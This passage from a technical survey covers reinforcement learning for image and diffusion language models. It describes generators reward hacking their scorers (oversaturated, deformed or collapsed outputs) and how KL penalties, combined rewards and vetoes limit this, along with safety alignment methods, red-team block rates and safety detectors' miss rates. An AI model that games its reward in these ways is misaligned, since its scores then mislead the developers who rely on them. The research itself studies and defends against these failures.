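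Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared different rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro. Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and the scores collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Rewards for showing the right objects led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. All the rewards allowed physical errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Janus-Pro is an autoregressive model, so these problems are not limited to diffusion models.

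To find out why training didn't correct the errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one deformed and one undeformed image for the same prompt. The table lists how often each scorer gave the undeformed image the higher score, counting a tie as half.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 65% | 92 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 58% | 143 |
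| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 51% | 0 |
| Aesthetic score | 42% | 0 |

The deformed image got the higher aesthetic score more often than the undeformed one did. Results like this also limit what researchers can conclude from automatic quality scores, because many papers use the same scorers to check for reward hacking.

### Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty. In the table, the reward column shows scores on each task's test prompts, and the other columns show scores on a separate set of varied prompts.

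| Training | Reward | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Legible text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Legible text, penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

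Without the penalty, the model trained on GenEval drew the right objects, but its pictures were much worse. The penalty prevented most of this decline in quality and hardly changed the reward. All three quality scores fell without the penalty, so the result holds even though DeQA failed to detect deformed objects in Hong's test. Because of that failure, a DeQA score of 4.01 doesn't rule out misshapen hands or rackets.

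When the model was trained on PickScore without a penalty, its images converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly the same picture. Training with the penalty preserved the variety. Every score in the table is still higher for the model trained without the penalty than for the original model, but the scores rate one image at a time, so they don't measure variety. A generator that produces its best picture for a prompt every time gets the highest possible average.

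This problem predates Flow-GRPO. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) applied DDPO to a face generator, with the aesthetic score as the reward. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new faces clustered around the original model's highest-scoring face.

### Is the penalty just a way of stopping early?

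Black and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no general method prevents reward hacking. They cited Gao and colleagues, who suggested that existing remedies, including the KL penalty, may be equivalent in practice to early stopping. If so, a developer could leave out the penalty and keep the last version of the model before it deteriorates. Liu and colleagues, however, report that the two are not equivalent, because training with the penalty can reach the same reward as training without it and still preserve image quality, although it takes longer.

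The dispute is over whether a penalised model makes better images than an unpenalised one with the same reward. The two GenEval models finished with equal rewards and very different DeQA scores, which supports Liu and colleagues but doesn't settle the question. GenEval has a maximum of 1, so the unpenalised model may have approached 0.95 while its pictures were still good, and then deteriorated with little further change in reward. A fair test of early stopping would use the version of the unpenalised model from when it first reached 0.95.

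Whether the penalty acts differently from early stopping could depend on the reward. Once a reward such as GenEval levels off, the penalty still pulls the model back towards the original, which early stopping cannot do. With a preference score that keeps rising, the two may behave more alike. Neither fully prevents reward hacking. Liu and colleagues still saw it occasionally on certain prompts with the penalty, and Clark and colleagues got better results than with either method by shrinking the adapters' contribution after training.

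### Are images more prone to reward hacking than text?

In the introduction to their survey of GRPO methods, Liu, He and Li state that reward models for visual tasks are more susceptible to reward hacking, but they cite no comparison there. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a program can often verify properties of text, such as whether an answer is correct, while rewards for images are often imperfect stand-ins for human preference.

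That argument compares kinds of reward more than it compares images with text. A language model that learns from a preference model also has an imperfect reward, which is why Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty. The check on lettering is among the most exact rewards for images, but image quality still fell when Flow-GRPO used it without a penalty, because the check measured only the lettering.

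A controlled comparison would train a language model and an image generator on reward models that predict human choices equally well, let both drift equally far from their originals, and have people judge the outputs. The experiments described above trained only image generators, so they can't show how the two compare. Counting known examples wouldn't help much, because anyone can see that a picture has turned into noise but people may not notice that a fluent answer is wrong.

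### Combining rewards

Training on several rewards at once makes it harder for a model to raise the total reward by exploiting a single flaw. In Hong's experiment, combining HPS with the object detector gave steadier, more moderate improvements than either alone. The images were still oversaturated and deformed, and none of the combined rewards penalised deformities.

Hong and colleagues therefore added ArtifactReward, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model whose instruction they optimised automatically on about 200 labelled images. Its score is the probability it assigns to the answer that an image has no unrealistic artefacts. It gave the higher score to the image without artefacts in 80% of the test pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The overall score rose with every reward they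 combined it with.

Ban and colleagues tested a more complex combination on FLUX.2-dev. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the model trained with either Arena's preference model or PickScore as the preference reward to the original.

| Rewards in training | Arena's model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| The same, plus a penalty for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 58.1% |
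| The same, plus a veto on known tricks | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Even a preference model trained on 5 million votes produced no real improvement on its own. The checklist alone was worse, at 36.6%, and washed out detail. When trained with both, the generator sometimes added objects to make the requested content easier to recognise. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The penalty for additions discourages this, but applies only to prompts that call for strict adherence. When Ban and colleagues applied it to all prompts, the win rate with Arena's model fell from 64.2% to 60.5% because the penalty also suppressed harmless background detail.

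The veto targets two tricks that they found by examining 205 failures, which were garbled lettering and photographic realism in place of a requested drawing style. If a detector finds one of these faults, the preference reward $z$, scaled to average zero, becomes

$$\bar z = z - \max(z, 0).$$

An image with a fault and a preference reward of 1.5 therefore gets 0, while a faulty image with a reward of −0.5 stays at −0.5. An image without the fault gets no bonus. When Ban and colleagues instead gave a bonus for passing the detectors, the win rate was only 52.6% with Arena's model, probably because the bonus was one more reward to exploit.

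The veto changed which prompts the model failed on but didn't raise its overall win rate. The model trained without the veto clearly lost to the original on 204 of 1,000 prompts, and the model trained with it clearly lost on 234. Only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging the two models' weights combined some of their strengths.

Voters on Arena also preferred the result. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The version without the veto or averaging reached 1,190, which is within the margin of error of 1,202. The preference model and the training prompts came from the same website as the final votes, so the improvement may be smaller for other users. Each version was trained only once.

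GRPO can turn a tiny difference between two images' reward scores into a large advantage. *Pref-GRPO* avoids this by fitting preferences between pairs of images instead of separate scores. Liu, He and Li list this benefit in their summary of the method but give no measured gain.

### Keeping images realistic and varied

Another remedy anchors the generator to real pictures. DDRL, which Liu, He and Li describe, adds the term

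$$\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\mathrm{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

to the training loss. This is a forward KL, so it charges the model for giving low probability to images in the data. Minimising it amounts to making real images more probable, which ordinary denoising training already does approximately. Liu, He and Li report that its developers tested it in more than a million GPU-hours of experiments with 10,000 human evaluations. Their account doesn't include a figure for how much reward hacking it prevented.

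GARDO penalizes the generator for moving away from a reference model, but only where the reward model is uncertain, because a high score there is more likely to be a mistake. It updates the reference model during training so that the penalty doesn't hold the generator to an outdated starting point. It also increases the reward for varied images.

DiverseGRPO rewards variety directly. It sorts the images for each prompt into clusters of similar content and adds $\lambda/|C|$ to each image's reward, where $|C|$ is the number of images in its cluster. If 20 of 24 images show a dog from the front and 4 show it from the side, each side view gets five times the bonus of each front view. The method also strengthens the KL penalty in the early denoising steps, which determine the layout. According to Liu, He and Li, it increased a measure of variety by 13% to 18% at the same image quality. They also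 report that DRIFT, which varies the prompts during training and adjusts the reward, increased variety by 9% to 43% with equally good alignment.

Barceló and colleagues add noise to an existing image up to an intermediate level and train only the steps from there to the finished image, leaving the early steps unchanged. The model keeps more of its original variety without lowering the average reward. But Shen and colleagues found that training on late steps made oversaturation more common. A method that protects the variety of layouts may therefore make the generator more susceptible to a reward model's colour biases.

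SOLACE can also repair some of the damage from training on another reward. Kim and Cho applied it to models already trained with Flow-GRPO. Scores for composition, legible text and fit to the prompt improved, while the score used as the Flow-GRPO reward fell slightly.

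## Does training a model to avoid harmful output carry over to image generators?

The rewards discussed so far measure how well a picture fits its prompt and how good it looks. Alignment also teaches language models to decline some requests and explain why. A model that outputs only pictures can't explain a refusal, so either it produces a harmless picture or another component has to decline the request.

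### What takes the place of a refusal?

Preference training needs a preferred output for each harmful request, and for a language model this is usually a refusal. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three substitutes for a refusal on Stable Diffusion 1.5: a black image, the harmful image overlaid with a warning sign, and a harmless picture of a similar scene. In the table, "flagged" is the share of images for harmful prompts that two automatic detectors, Q16 and NudeNet, classified as inappropriate. The other columns cover ordinary captions. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. CLIPScore measures how well images match their captions.

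| Preferred image | Flagged | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| Black image | 21% | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Warning sign | 16% | 70.0 | 33.1 |
| Harmless similar scene | 7% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

Training towards the harmless scene reduced harm the most, probably because that scene differs from the harmful image mainly in the harmful features. A black image differs in almost every value, and training towards it also damaged ordinary pictures. The drawback of the harmless scene is that users get something other than what they asked for, with no explanation.

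A model that produces both words and pictures can refuse a request in words, as a language model does. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes an experiment with Janus-Pro, which generates text and images as one sequence of tokens. The researchers used pictures of feet as a stand-in for forbidden content and trained the model on 110 forbidden and 110 ordinary requests. It learned to answer forbidden requests with a sentence of refusal and ordinary ones with the token that begins an image. In tests, it always gave one of these two responses. A standalone diffusion model has no initial step that selects between a refusal and an image, because sampling starts from noise whatever the prompt is.

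### Preference pairs for safety

AlignGuard, first released as SafetyDPO, trains on pairs of images that no person had to label. A language model wrote prompts about 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful concept while changing as little else as possible. The image generator made a picture for each version. The dataset, CoProV2, contains 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 of them for training.

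Let $c^u$ and $x^u$ be the harmful prompt and its image, and $c^s$ and $x^s$ the harmless ones. Training applies the DPO loss for diffusion models twice:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^s \succ x^u \mid c^u) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^s \succ x^u \mid c^s).$$

The first term trains the model to produce the harmless image when given a harmful prompt. On its own, this term rewards the model for ignoring part of the prompt. The second term preserves the link between the harmless prompt and its own image. Without the second term, the detectors flagged 16% of images instead of 7%, and CLIPScore fell to 30.8.

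Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a separate low-rank adapter for each category and then merged them. They ran a sample of harmful prompts through the adapters and took each unit of the merged adapter from the one that most often responded most strongly at that position. Even an adapter trained on a single category reduced harm in all the others. The hate adapter alone brought the average down to 14%, possibly because different kinds of harmful image share visual features such as blood.

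### Removing concepts from the weights

Concept removal starts from a list of things the model should no longer generate. ESD fine-tunes the denoising network to suppress them, while UCE edits the attention layers through which the prompt influences the picture. SLD steers each denoising step away from unsafe concepts without changing the weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared all three with AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5. I2P and Unsafe Diffusion are sets of human-written prompts that AlignGuard was not trained on.

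| Method | Flagged, CoProV2 | Flagged, I2P | Flagged, Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| SLD | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.5 | 32.2 |
| ESD | 22% | 25% | 21% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

AlignGuard's 7% is close to the lowest value possible on this measure, since the detectors also flagged 6% of images made from captions of everyday photographs. But the comparison with the other three methods was uneven. They collapsed on 723 concepts, so they received only the names of the seven categories, while AlignGuard learned from the full set of prompts and images. The table is therefore better evidence that preference pairs work for many concepts at once than that they remove any one concept more thoroughly. AlignGuard also reduced image quality more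 on a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, where the flagged share fell from 49% to 9% but FID rose from 68.9 to 75.2.

Removing one concept can affect others. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tested removal on everyday objects because recognition software can check whether they appear. The researchers found that removing a concept could damage neighbouring concepts and cause attributes to pass to other objects. Narrower versions of the concept could also survive, such as "red car" after "car" was removed. They didn't test methods that fine-tune the network, so these results may not apply to ESD.

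### Safety as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward for matching the prompt favours harmful images whenever the prompt asks for one. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO and first tried multiplying the matching score by −1 for harmful prompts. This penalises images that match the prompt but doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. The average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID (lower is better) rose from 91 to 167.

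Their solution changes the target. The reward is HPSv2's score, the similarity $z_x \cdot z_c$ between two vectors of length 1 that represent the image and the prompt. Let $v$ be the direction from the average of some unsafe descriptions to the average of some safe ones, also scaled to length 1. If $z_c \cdot v$ is negative, the method treats the prompt as harmful and replaces $z_c$ with

$$z'_c = \frac{z_c + \alpha v}{\|z_c + \alpha v\|}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

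If $z_c \cdot v = -0.3$, the new target has a similarity of +0.21 to the safe direction and still 0.87 to the original prompt. The model therefore gets the highest reward for a safe picture of roughly the same scene, much as in AlignGuard, but the developers need only prompts, not image pairs. They used about 1,900 prompts about nudity and 7,100 about things like counting and position.

On I2P, the share of images that Q16 flagged fell from 48.9% to 18.1%. The share also fell for violence and self-harm, although training had focused on nudity. NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell from 646 to 31. A version that used only unsafe descriptions to define the direction lowered the count to 15, but Q16 still flagged 33.4% of its images. Kumar and colleagues quote the 18.1% and the 15 together in their summary, though no single version achieved both. The count is a loose measure of harm, since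 342 of the original 646 detections were feet, bellies and armpits.

Results on ordinary prompts were mixed. GenEval rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, partly because the training prompts resembled the test. Training on nudity prompts alone raised it to 44.1%. FID on everyday captions worsened from 37.4 to 52.3, while UCE left it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to training on generated images, not to lower quality, and support this with selected examples. After the safety training, unsafe scores were close to zero with all nine samplers they tried, including deterministic ones.

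In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) freeze the generator and train a small second network with PPO. Every few steps, this network receives summary statistics of the noisy image and an estimate of how unsafe the finished image will be. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to suppress the unsafe part of the noise prediction. The reward combines the drop in the unsafe score after each intervention with the quality and safety of the finished image.

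On harmful prompts for Stable Diffusion 3, the learned controller reduced the share of images flagged as harmful from 44% to 23%. SAFREE, an earlier method that doesn't use reinforcement learning, also reached 23%, but the controller's images were of better quality, with an FID of 16.3 compared with 17.0 for SAFREE. Removing the rewards at individual steps raised the flagged share on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from about 20% to 31%, which fits the earlier evidence that a single reward at the end gives a noisy signal.

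### Losses that the usual scores miss

A model can get worse at following ordinary prompts even when its FID and CLIPScore change little. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) retested several methods with TIFA, which checks an image against each detail of its prompt. DES had improved FID from 17.2 to 16.2 and lowered CLIPScore by only one point, but its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, with the largest drop on prompts about food. AdvUnlearn scored 63.1 on TIFA.

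DES and AdvUnlearn both train the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. They move harmful prompts towards harmless ones, but they also move ordinary prompts closer together. DES shrank the spread of prompts to 80% of its original size, and AdvUnlearn shrank it to 72%. This makes prompts that differ only in a number or a colour harder to tell apart. When Yousaf and colleagues added penalties that preserve the spread and the similarities between neighbouring prompts, the TIFA score recovered to 75.4. AlignGuard tests ordinary prompts only with FID and CLIPScore, so its results don't rule out a similar loss.

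### The layers around a deployed model

Companies that run image generators as a service can add protection outside the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several layers. Filters reduce the amount of sexual and other harmful material in the training data. Before a request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. A separate safety model then checks the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished image, and can block the result.

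The card describes screening prompts but not rewriting them for safety. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Images 2.0, describes a "thinking mode" that uses reasoning and web searches to develop a basic prompt, but presents it as a way to make better images. Outside checks are still needed even when language and image generation are closely linked. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built directly into GPT-4o, and OpenAI has used safety classifiers on text and images since launching that feature.

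OpenAI tested the whole Images 2.5 system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table gives results for the Sunburst version of the model.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
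| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

These prompts are much harder than normal traffic, so the last column doesn't give the rate for ordinary use. Even very low rates matter, though. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November announcement of the next version, puts use at 4 billion images a week, so one unsafe image in a million would mean 4,000 a week.

### How much of the safety is in the image model?

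Only a tenth of the prompts for sexual content led to a safe image, so the checks around the model prevent most of the harmful output in that category. Across all categories, the checks stopped about 95% of the requests that didn't lead to a safe image.

The 77% of prompts that did end in a safe image are harder to interpret. The model may never have learned to draw some of the requested content, because its training data was filtered. It may have had the kind of safety training described above, or the prompt may have failed to produce what its writer intended. OpenAI describes the data filtering but doesn't disclose whether the image model had any further safety training, and gives no results with the checks switched off. Requests blocked before an image is made don't show what the model would have drawn.

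Tests from outside can measure only the combined system. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 commercial generators 669 requests for images that are harmful because of what they help someone do, such as forged records or posters with dangerous medical advice. The systems refused 2.45% of the requests on average, and GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.4%. Three AI judges rated from 1 to 5 how well the images would serve the harmful purpose, and the systems' averages ranged from 3.5 to 4.2. These ratings agreed closely with people's on a sample of 300 images. Systems that followed prompts more accurately also tended to make more usable harmful images.

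Many of these images would look harmless without their text, which may explain why existing detectors miss them. Five dedicated safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of a sample of 500. One of them, Llama Guard 4, caught 14.6% from the image alone and 43% when it also had the prompt. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% with a general safety policy and 90.8% when Zhu and colleagues had it check separately for harmful content, real potential for harm and visual support for the harmful purpose. Neither approach wrongly flagged any of 200 harmless images.

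A company can add a check like this without retraining its generator, whereas AlignGuard would need new image pairs for each new kind of harm. But anyone who can download a generator's weights can run it without the check. The developer of such a generator can rely only on keeping harmful material out of the training data and on further training to change the weights.

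## Does the difference come from images or from diffusion?

The usual comparison is between a language model that writes token by token and an image generator that uses diffusion. The two differ in both medium and generation method, so comparing them can't show which difference causes a given difficulty. Diffusion language models and image generators that produce one token at a time are less common, but they help separate the two effects.

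| | Token by token | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-3, Llama 3.1 | LLaDA, Dream |
| Images | LlamaGen, Janus-Pro, SimpleAR | Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 |

If a difficulty affects both kinds of diffusion model but neither kind of token-by-token model, it probably comes from diffusion. If it affects only the image generators, it probably comes from images. A third variable complicates the comparison, because Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 work with continuous numbers, while all the other models in the table work with discrete tokens.

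### Text from a row of blanks

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks. At each step the network predicts a token for every blank. The sampler keeps some of these predictions, usually the most confident ones, and turns the others back into blanks. To train the network, developers hide each token of a real text with probability $t$ and minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\text{hidden}} \log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right],$$

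where $x_t$ is the text with blanks and $x_0^i$ is the original token at position $i$. Ma and colleagues give this as the standard objective, and it is an ELBO, like the squared error for images. LLaDA learned this way from scratch, while the developers of Dream converted an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5.

Suppose such a model writes "dark blue" one word at a time and is equally likely to fill either blank first. If it starts with "dark", the probabilities of the two words might be 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.30. If it starts with "blue", they might be 0.4 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.36. The probability of the text is the average of the two products, 0.33. A text of 256 tokens has about $10^{507}$ possible orders, so nobody can compute its probability exactly, even though every token is discrete. Researchers use the same two substitutes as for images, the ELBO and the trajectory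 estimate.

Training a diffusion language model also takes more passes through the network. An ordinary language model can process a finished answer in one pass. In a diffusion language model, each position uses the whole text, so filling in a blank changes the computation at every position. The exact policy gradient therefore needs a separate pass for each step, and Kunde and colleagues put the usual number of steps between 100 and 1,000.

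### Reinforcement learning with blanks

Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, point out that every step involves two decisions: which tokens to predict and which positions to keep. Earlier methods adjusted only the first. The usual sampler always keeps the most confident positions, so the choice of positions has no probability for a policy gradient to adjust. Flow-GRPO faced a similar obstacle with the ODE, and the remedy is similar too. Raajesh and colleagues make the choice random, with probabilities that depend on the model's confidence. If three predicted tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the sampler keeps their positions first with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17% (at a temperature of 1). The policy gradient then has two terms:

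$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(c,x_0)\sum_t \Big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat x_t \mid x_t, c) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(U_t \mid \hat x_t, x_t, c)\Big)\right].$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the set of predicted tokens and $U_t$ is the set of positions the sampler keeps. Accuracy was 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points higher than with StepMerge, a trajectory method without the second term, in all 12 tests on mathematics and programming. Final accuracy on one of the mathematics tests varied by at most 0.2 points between repeated runs, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Image diffusion has no counterpart to the second term, because each denoising step changes every value in the array.

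The new method also reached the final accuracy of SPG, a strong method based on bounds like the ELBO, in 15 hours instead of 18. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, the ELBO needed far fewer images than the trajectory estimate. This may be because a token the sampler keeps becomes part of the finished text, while most of the Gaussian noise in a denoising step is unrelated to the score.

Kunde and colleagues reduce the number of training passes by updating the network at only $K$ steps of each trajectory. They choose the steps where the model is least certain, as measured by the entropy $H_t$ of its predictions. The error from leaving out the other steps is at most

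$$B\,\max_t |A_t| \sum_{t\ \text{left out}} H_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $B$ limits how strongly the network's scores for tokens respond to its weights. This follows from the shrinking softmax derivatives described earlier. The same rule would be of little use for a Gaussian policy, whose entropy training doesn't change. With 384 GPU-hours per run, $K = 8$ gave 86.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and both $K = 4$ and $K = 16$ gave 83.6%.

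A second version of the method estimates how much each step contributed. It fills all the remaining blanks at once with the most likely tokens, scores the result, and subtracts that score from the final output's score. Stepwise methods for images use the predicted image similarly. On LLaDA, the estimate raised accuracy from 93.6% to 94.3% on Sudoku and from 82.4% to 85.2% on Countdown, a number puzzle, but lowered it from 86.1% to 85.0% on GSM8K. Kunde and colleagues suggest that a partly filled Sudoku grid already contains part of the answer, while a half-finished mathematical argument may not.

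They also argue that it is practical to train image models on every step because they are orders of magnitude smaller than language models. This argument fits older image models better than recent ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 2.5 billion parameters, about a third as many as LLaDA.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw 16 steps at random from a trajectory of about 256, favouring the uncertain ones. Training on 16 steps takes about as much computation as generating the answer. Their method, RLDF, combines features of both probability estimates. The partly filled texts come from the sampler's real trajectory, but the network learns to predict the finished text, as in the ELBO, instead of only the next few tokens. Each update then uses about 13% of an answer's tokens, compared with 2% for predicting the next state. RLDF has to ignore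 finished tokens to which the network gives a probability below 0.2, because without this rule the average gradient size rose from 8 to 3,232.

All three teams trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy before and after training for answers of up to 512 tokens. MATH500 contains harder problems than GSM8K.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask-aware policy gradient | 79.8% → 87.1% | 34.6% → 44.2% |
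| Entropy-guided steps with stepwise advantages | 78.2% → 85.0% | 36.2% → 41.6% |
| RLDF | 83.0% → 84.9% | 40.8% → 45.0% |

The untrained model's MATH500 score differs by about six points between the papers, so the table doesn't show which method works best. RLDF made larger gains on Dream, where MATH500 rose from 38.0% to 48.6% for answers of up to 256 tokens. Dream needed only about 100 training steps, possibly because training revived skills inherited from Qwen2.5.

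### Images written like text

A token-by-token image generator needs a vocabulary of image tokens. A tokenizer divides an image into patches and replaces each patch with an entry from a learned codebook. The model generates these entries row by row, and a decoder turns them into a picture. SimpleAR represents a 1024 by 1024 pixel image as 4,096 tokens from a codebook of about 64,000 entries.

Most of the method for language models then works unchanged. In *AR-GRPO*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator LlamaGen with the usual states, actions and GRPO formula. They kept PPO's clip range of 0.2, whereas DDPO's Gaussian policy used 0.0001. The probability of a finished sequence is again a product of token probabilities, so DPO needs no new derivation either. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compared the two methods on this kind of generator and reported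 that DPO did better on tasks like those in training and GRPO on unfamiliar ones.

Software made for language models carries over as well. In *SimpleAR*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO in TRL, a training library for language models. A key-value cache cut the time per image from 228 to 150 seconds, and vLLM, a program for running language models, cut it to 14. GRPO raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's GenEval score from 0.53 to 0.59 when the reward was CLIP's match between picture and prompt, but only to 0.56 when the reward came from the preference model HPSv2.

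Yuan and colleagues also use classifier-free guidance, but they apply it to each token's scores instead of to a velocity. The extra network evaluation it requires is therefore not specific to diffusion.

### Problems that remain without diffusion

Yuan and colleagues rewarded LlamaGen for producing realistic, high-quality images that matched the prompt. The total reward kept rising, but the images eventually got worse, so the researchers evaluated versions trained for only 100 or 300 steps. They also tested the KL penalty on a small model that generates images of a requested class of object. Precision measures how many generated images resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety of real images the model covers.

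| Training | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.46 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 7.83 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 5.91 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The penalty preserved some variety, as it did with Flow-GRPO. The mechanism differs slightly, because LlamaGen's token probabilities became more concentrated during training, while a Gaussian policy's noise stays constant. The oversaturated and deformed images described earlier also came from a token-by-token generator, Janus-Pro.

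Image tokens cause some instability of their own. *STAGE* (2025) attributes it to conflicting gradients, which disrupt the model's token probabilities most when the learning rate is high and the KL penalty is weak. These conflicts arise easily because GRPO gives every token the advantage of its whole image, so the same patch of blue sky becomes more likely when it appears in a good image and less likely when it appears in a bad one. *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* (2026) found that images with higher and more variable token entropy tended to earn lower rewards. Its method trains mainly on the uncertain tokens and only keeps the confident ones close to the original model.

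Some newer image generators produce a coarse version of the whole image and then finer ones, generating many tokens in parallel at each scale. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) reports that this creates difficulties for reinforcement learning that don't arise when tokens are generated one at a time, row by row. Parallel generation can therefore complicate training even without diffusion.

### Planning in words before drawing

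Janus-Pro can generate both text and images, which allows a form of training that a standalone image generator doesn't support. In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had it write a plan for each picture before producing the image tokens. For a prompt about the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is located, the plan identified the flower as a tulip. A single GRPO loss covered both the plan and the image tokens. The reward was the average of scores from a preference model, an object detector and a model that answers questions about images.

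The score on WISE, a test of prompts that require knowledge, rose from 0.35 to 0.54. Training only the image tokens raised scores but reduced variety, measured by the Vendi score, from 6.98 to 6.26. Training the text plan as well raised variety to 8.20. Different plans probably lead to different pictures, so part of the exploration moves from image tokens to words.

### Hybrids and what developers report

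In a hybrid, a language model determines the image's content and a diffusion model renders it. In Tencent's *X-Omni* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model built from Qwen2.5-7B generates image tokens that describe content more than exact pixels, and a version of FLUX.1-dev turns these tokens into a picture.

GRPO trains only the language model and leaves the diffusion decoder fixed, which avoids the intractable probability. A policy gradient needs probabilities only for choices that depend on the weights being trained, so any randomness in the decoder just makes the reward noisier. The drawback is that reinforcement learning can't teach the decoder to draw better, only teach the language model to write tokens that the decoder handles well. Getting such tokens was one of Tencent's aims, because the decoder had learned from tokens extracted from real images, and the language model's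 own tokens were somewhat different.

Geng and colleagues used 1.5 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, then trained the model with GRPO on 180,000 prompts: 80,000 from Midjourney users, 50,000 that require lettering and 50,000 drawn from data on natural images. The reward combined HPSv2, UnifiedReward, a 32-billion-parameter model that scored how well images matched the prompt, and two programs that read lettering. During GRPO, the model's reward soon exceeded that of the best of several images from the fine-tuned model.

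They chose discrete tokens partly because reinforcement learning was less mature for diffusion models in July 2025, before most of the work on Flow-GRPO and its successors. The 2026 survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* reports that developers of leading commercial systems have since produced many GRPO variants for both flow matching and token-by-token generators. It also describes BLIP3o-NEXT, another hybrid trained with GRPO.

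According to the same survey, LongCat-Next argues that GRPO suits discrete tokens better because generating them is naturally a finite decision process. But denoising with a fixed number of steps is also a finite decision process. The main practical advantages of tokens are an exact probability for the finished sequence and importance ratios that work with ordinary clipping.

### Which cause explains which difference?

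The table compares the two intermediate kinds of model with continuous image diffusion.

| Feature of image diffusion | Also in text diffusion? | Also in token-by-token images? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intractable probability of the output | Yes | No | Diffusion |
| A prediction of the finished output at every step | Yes | No | Diffusion |
| Gaussian policy and its unusual importance ratios | No | No | Continuity |
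| Reward gradients that can reach the weights | No | No | Continuity |
| Randomness in the starting point | No | No | Starting from noise |
| Reliance on imperfect models of visual quality | No | Yes | Medium |

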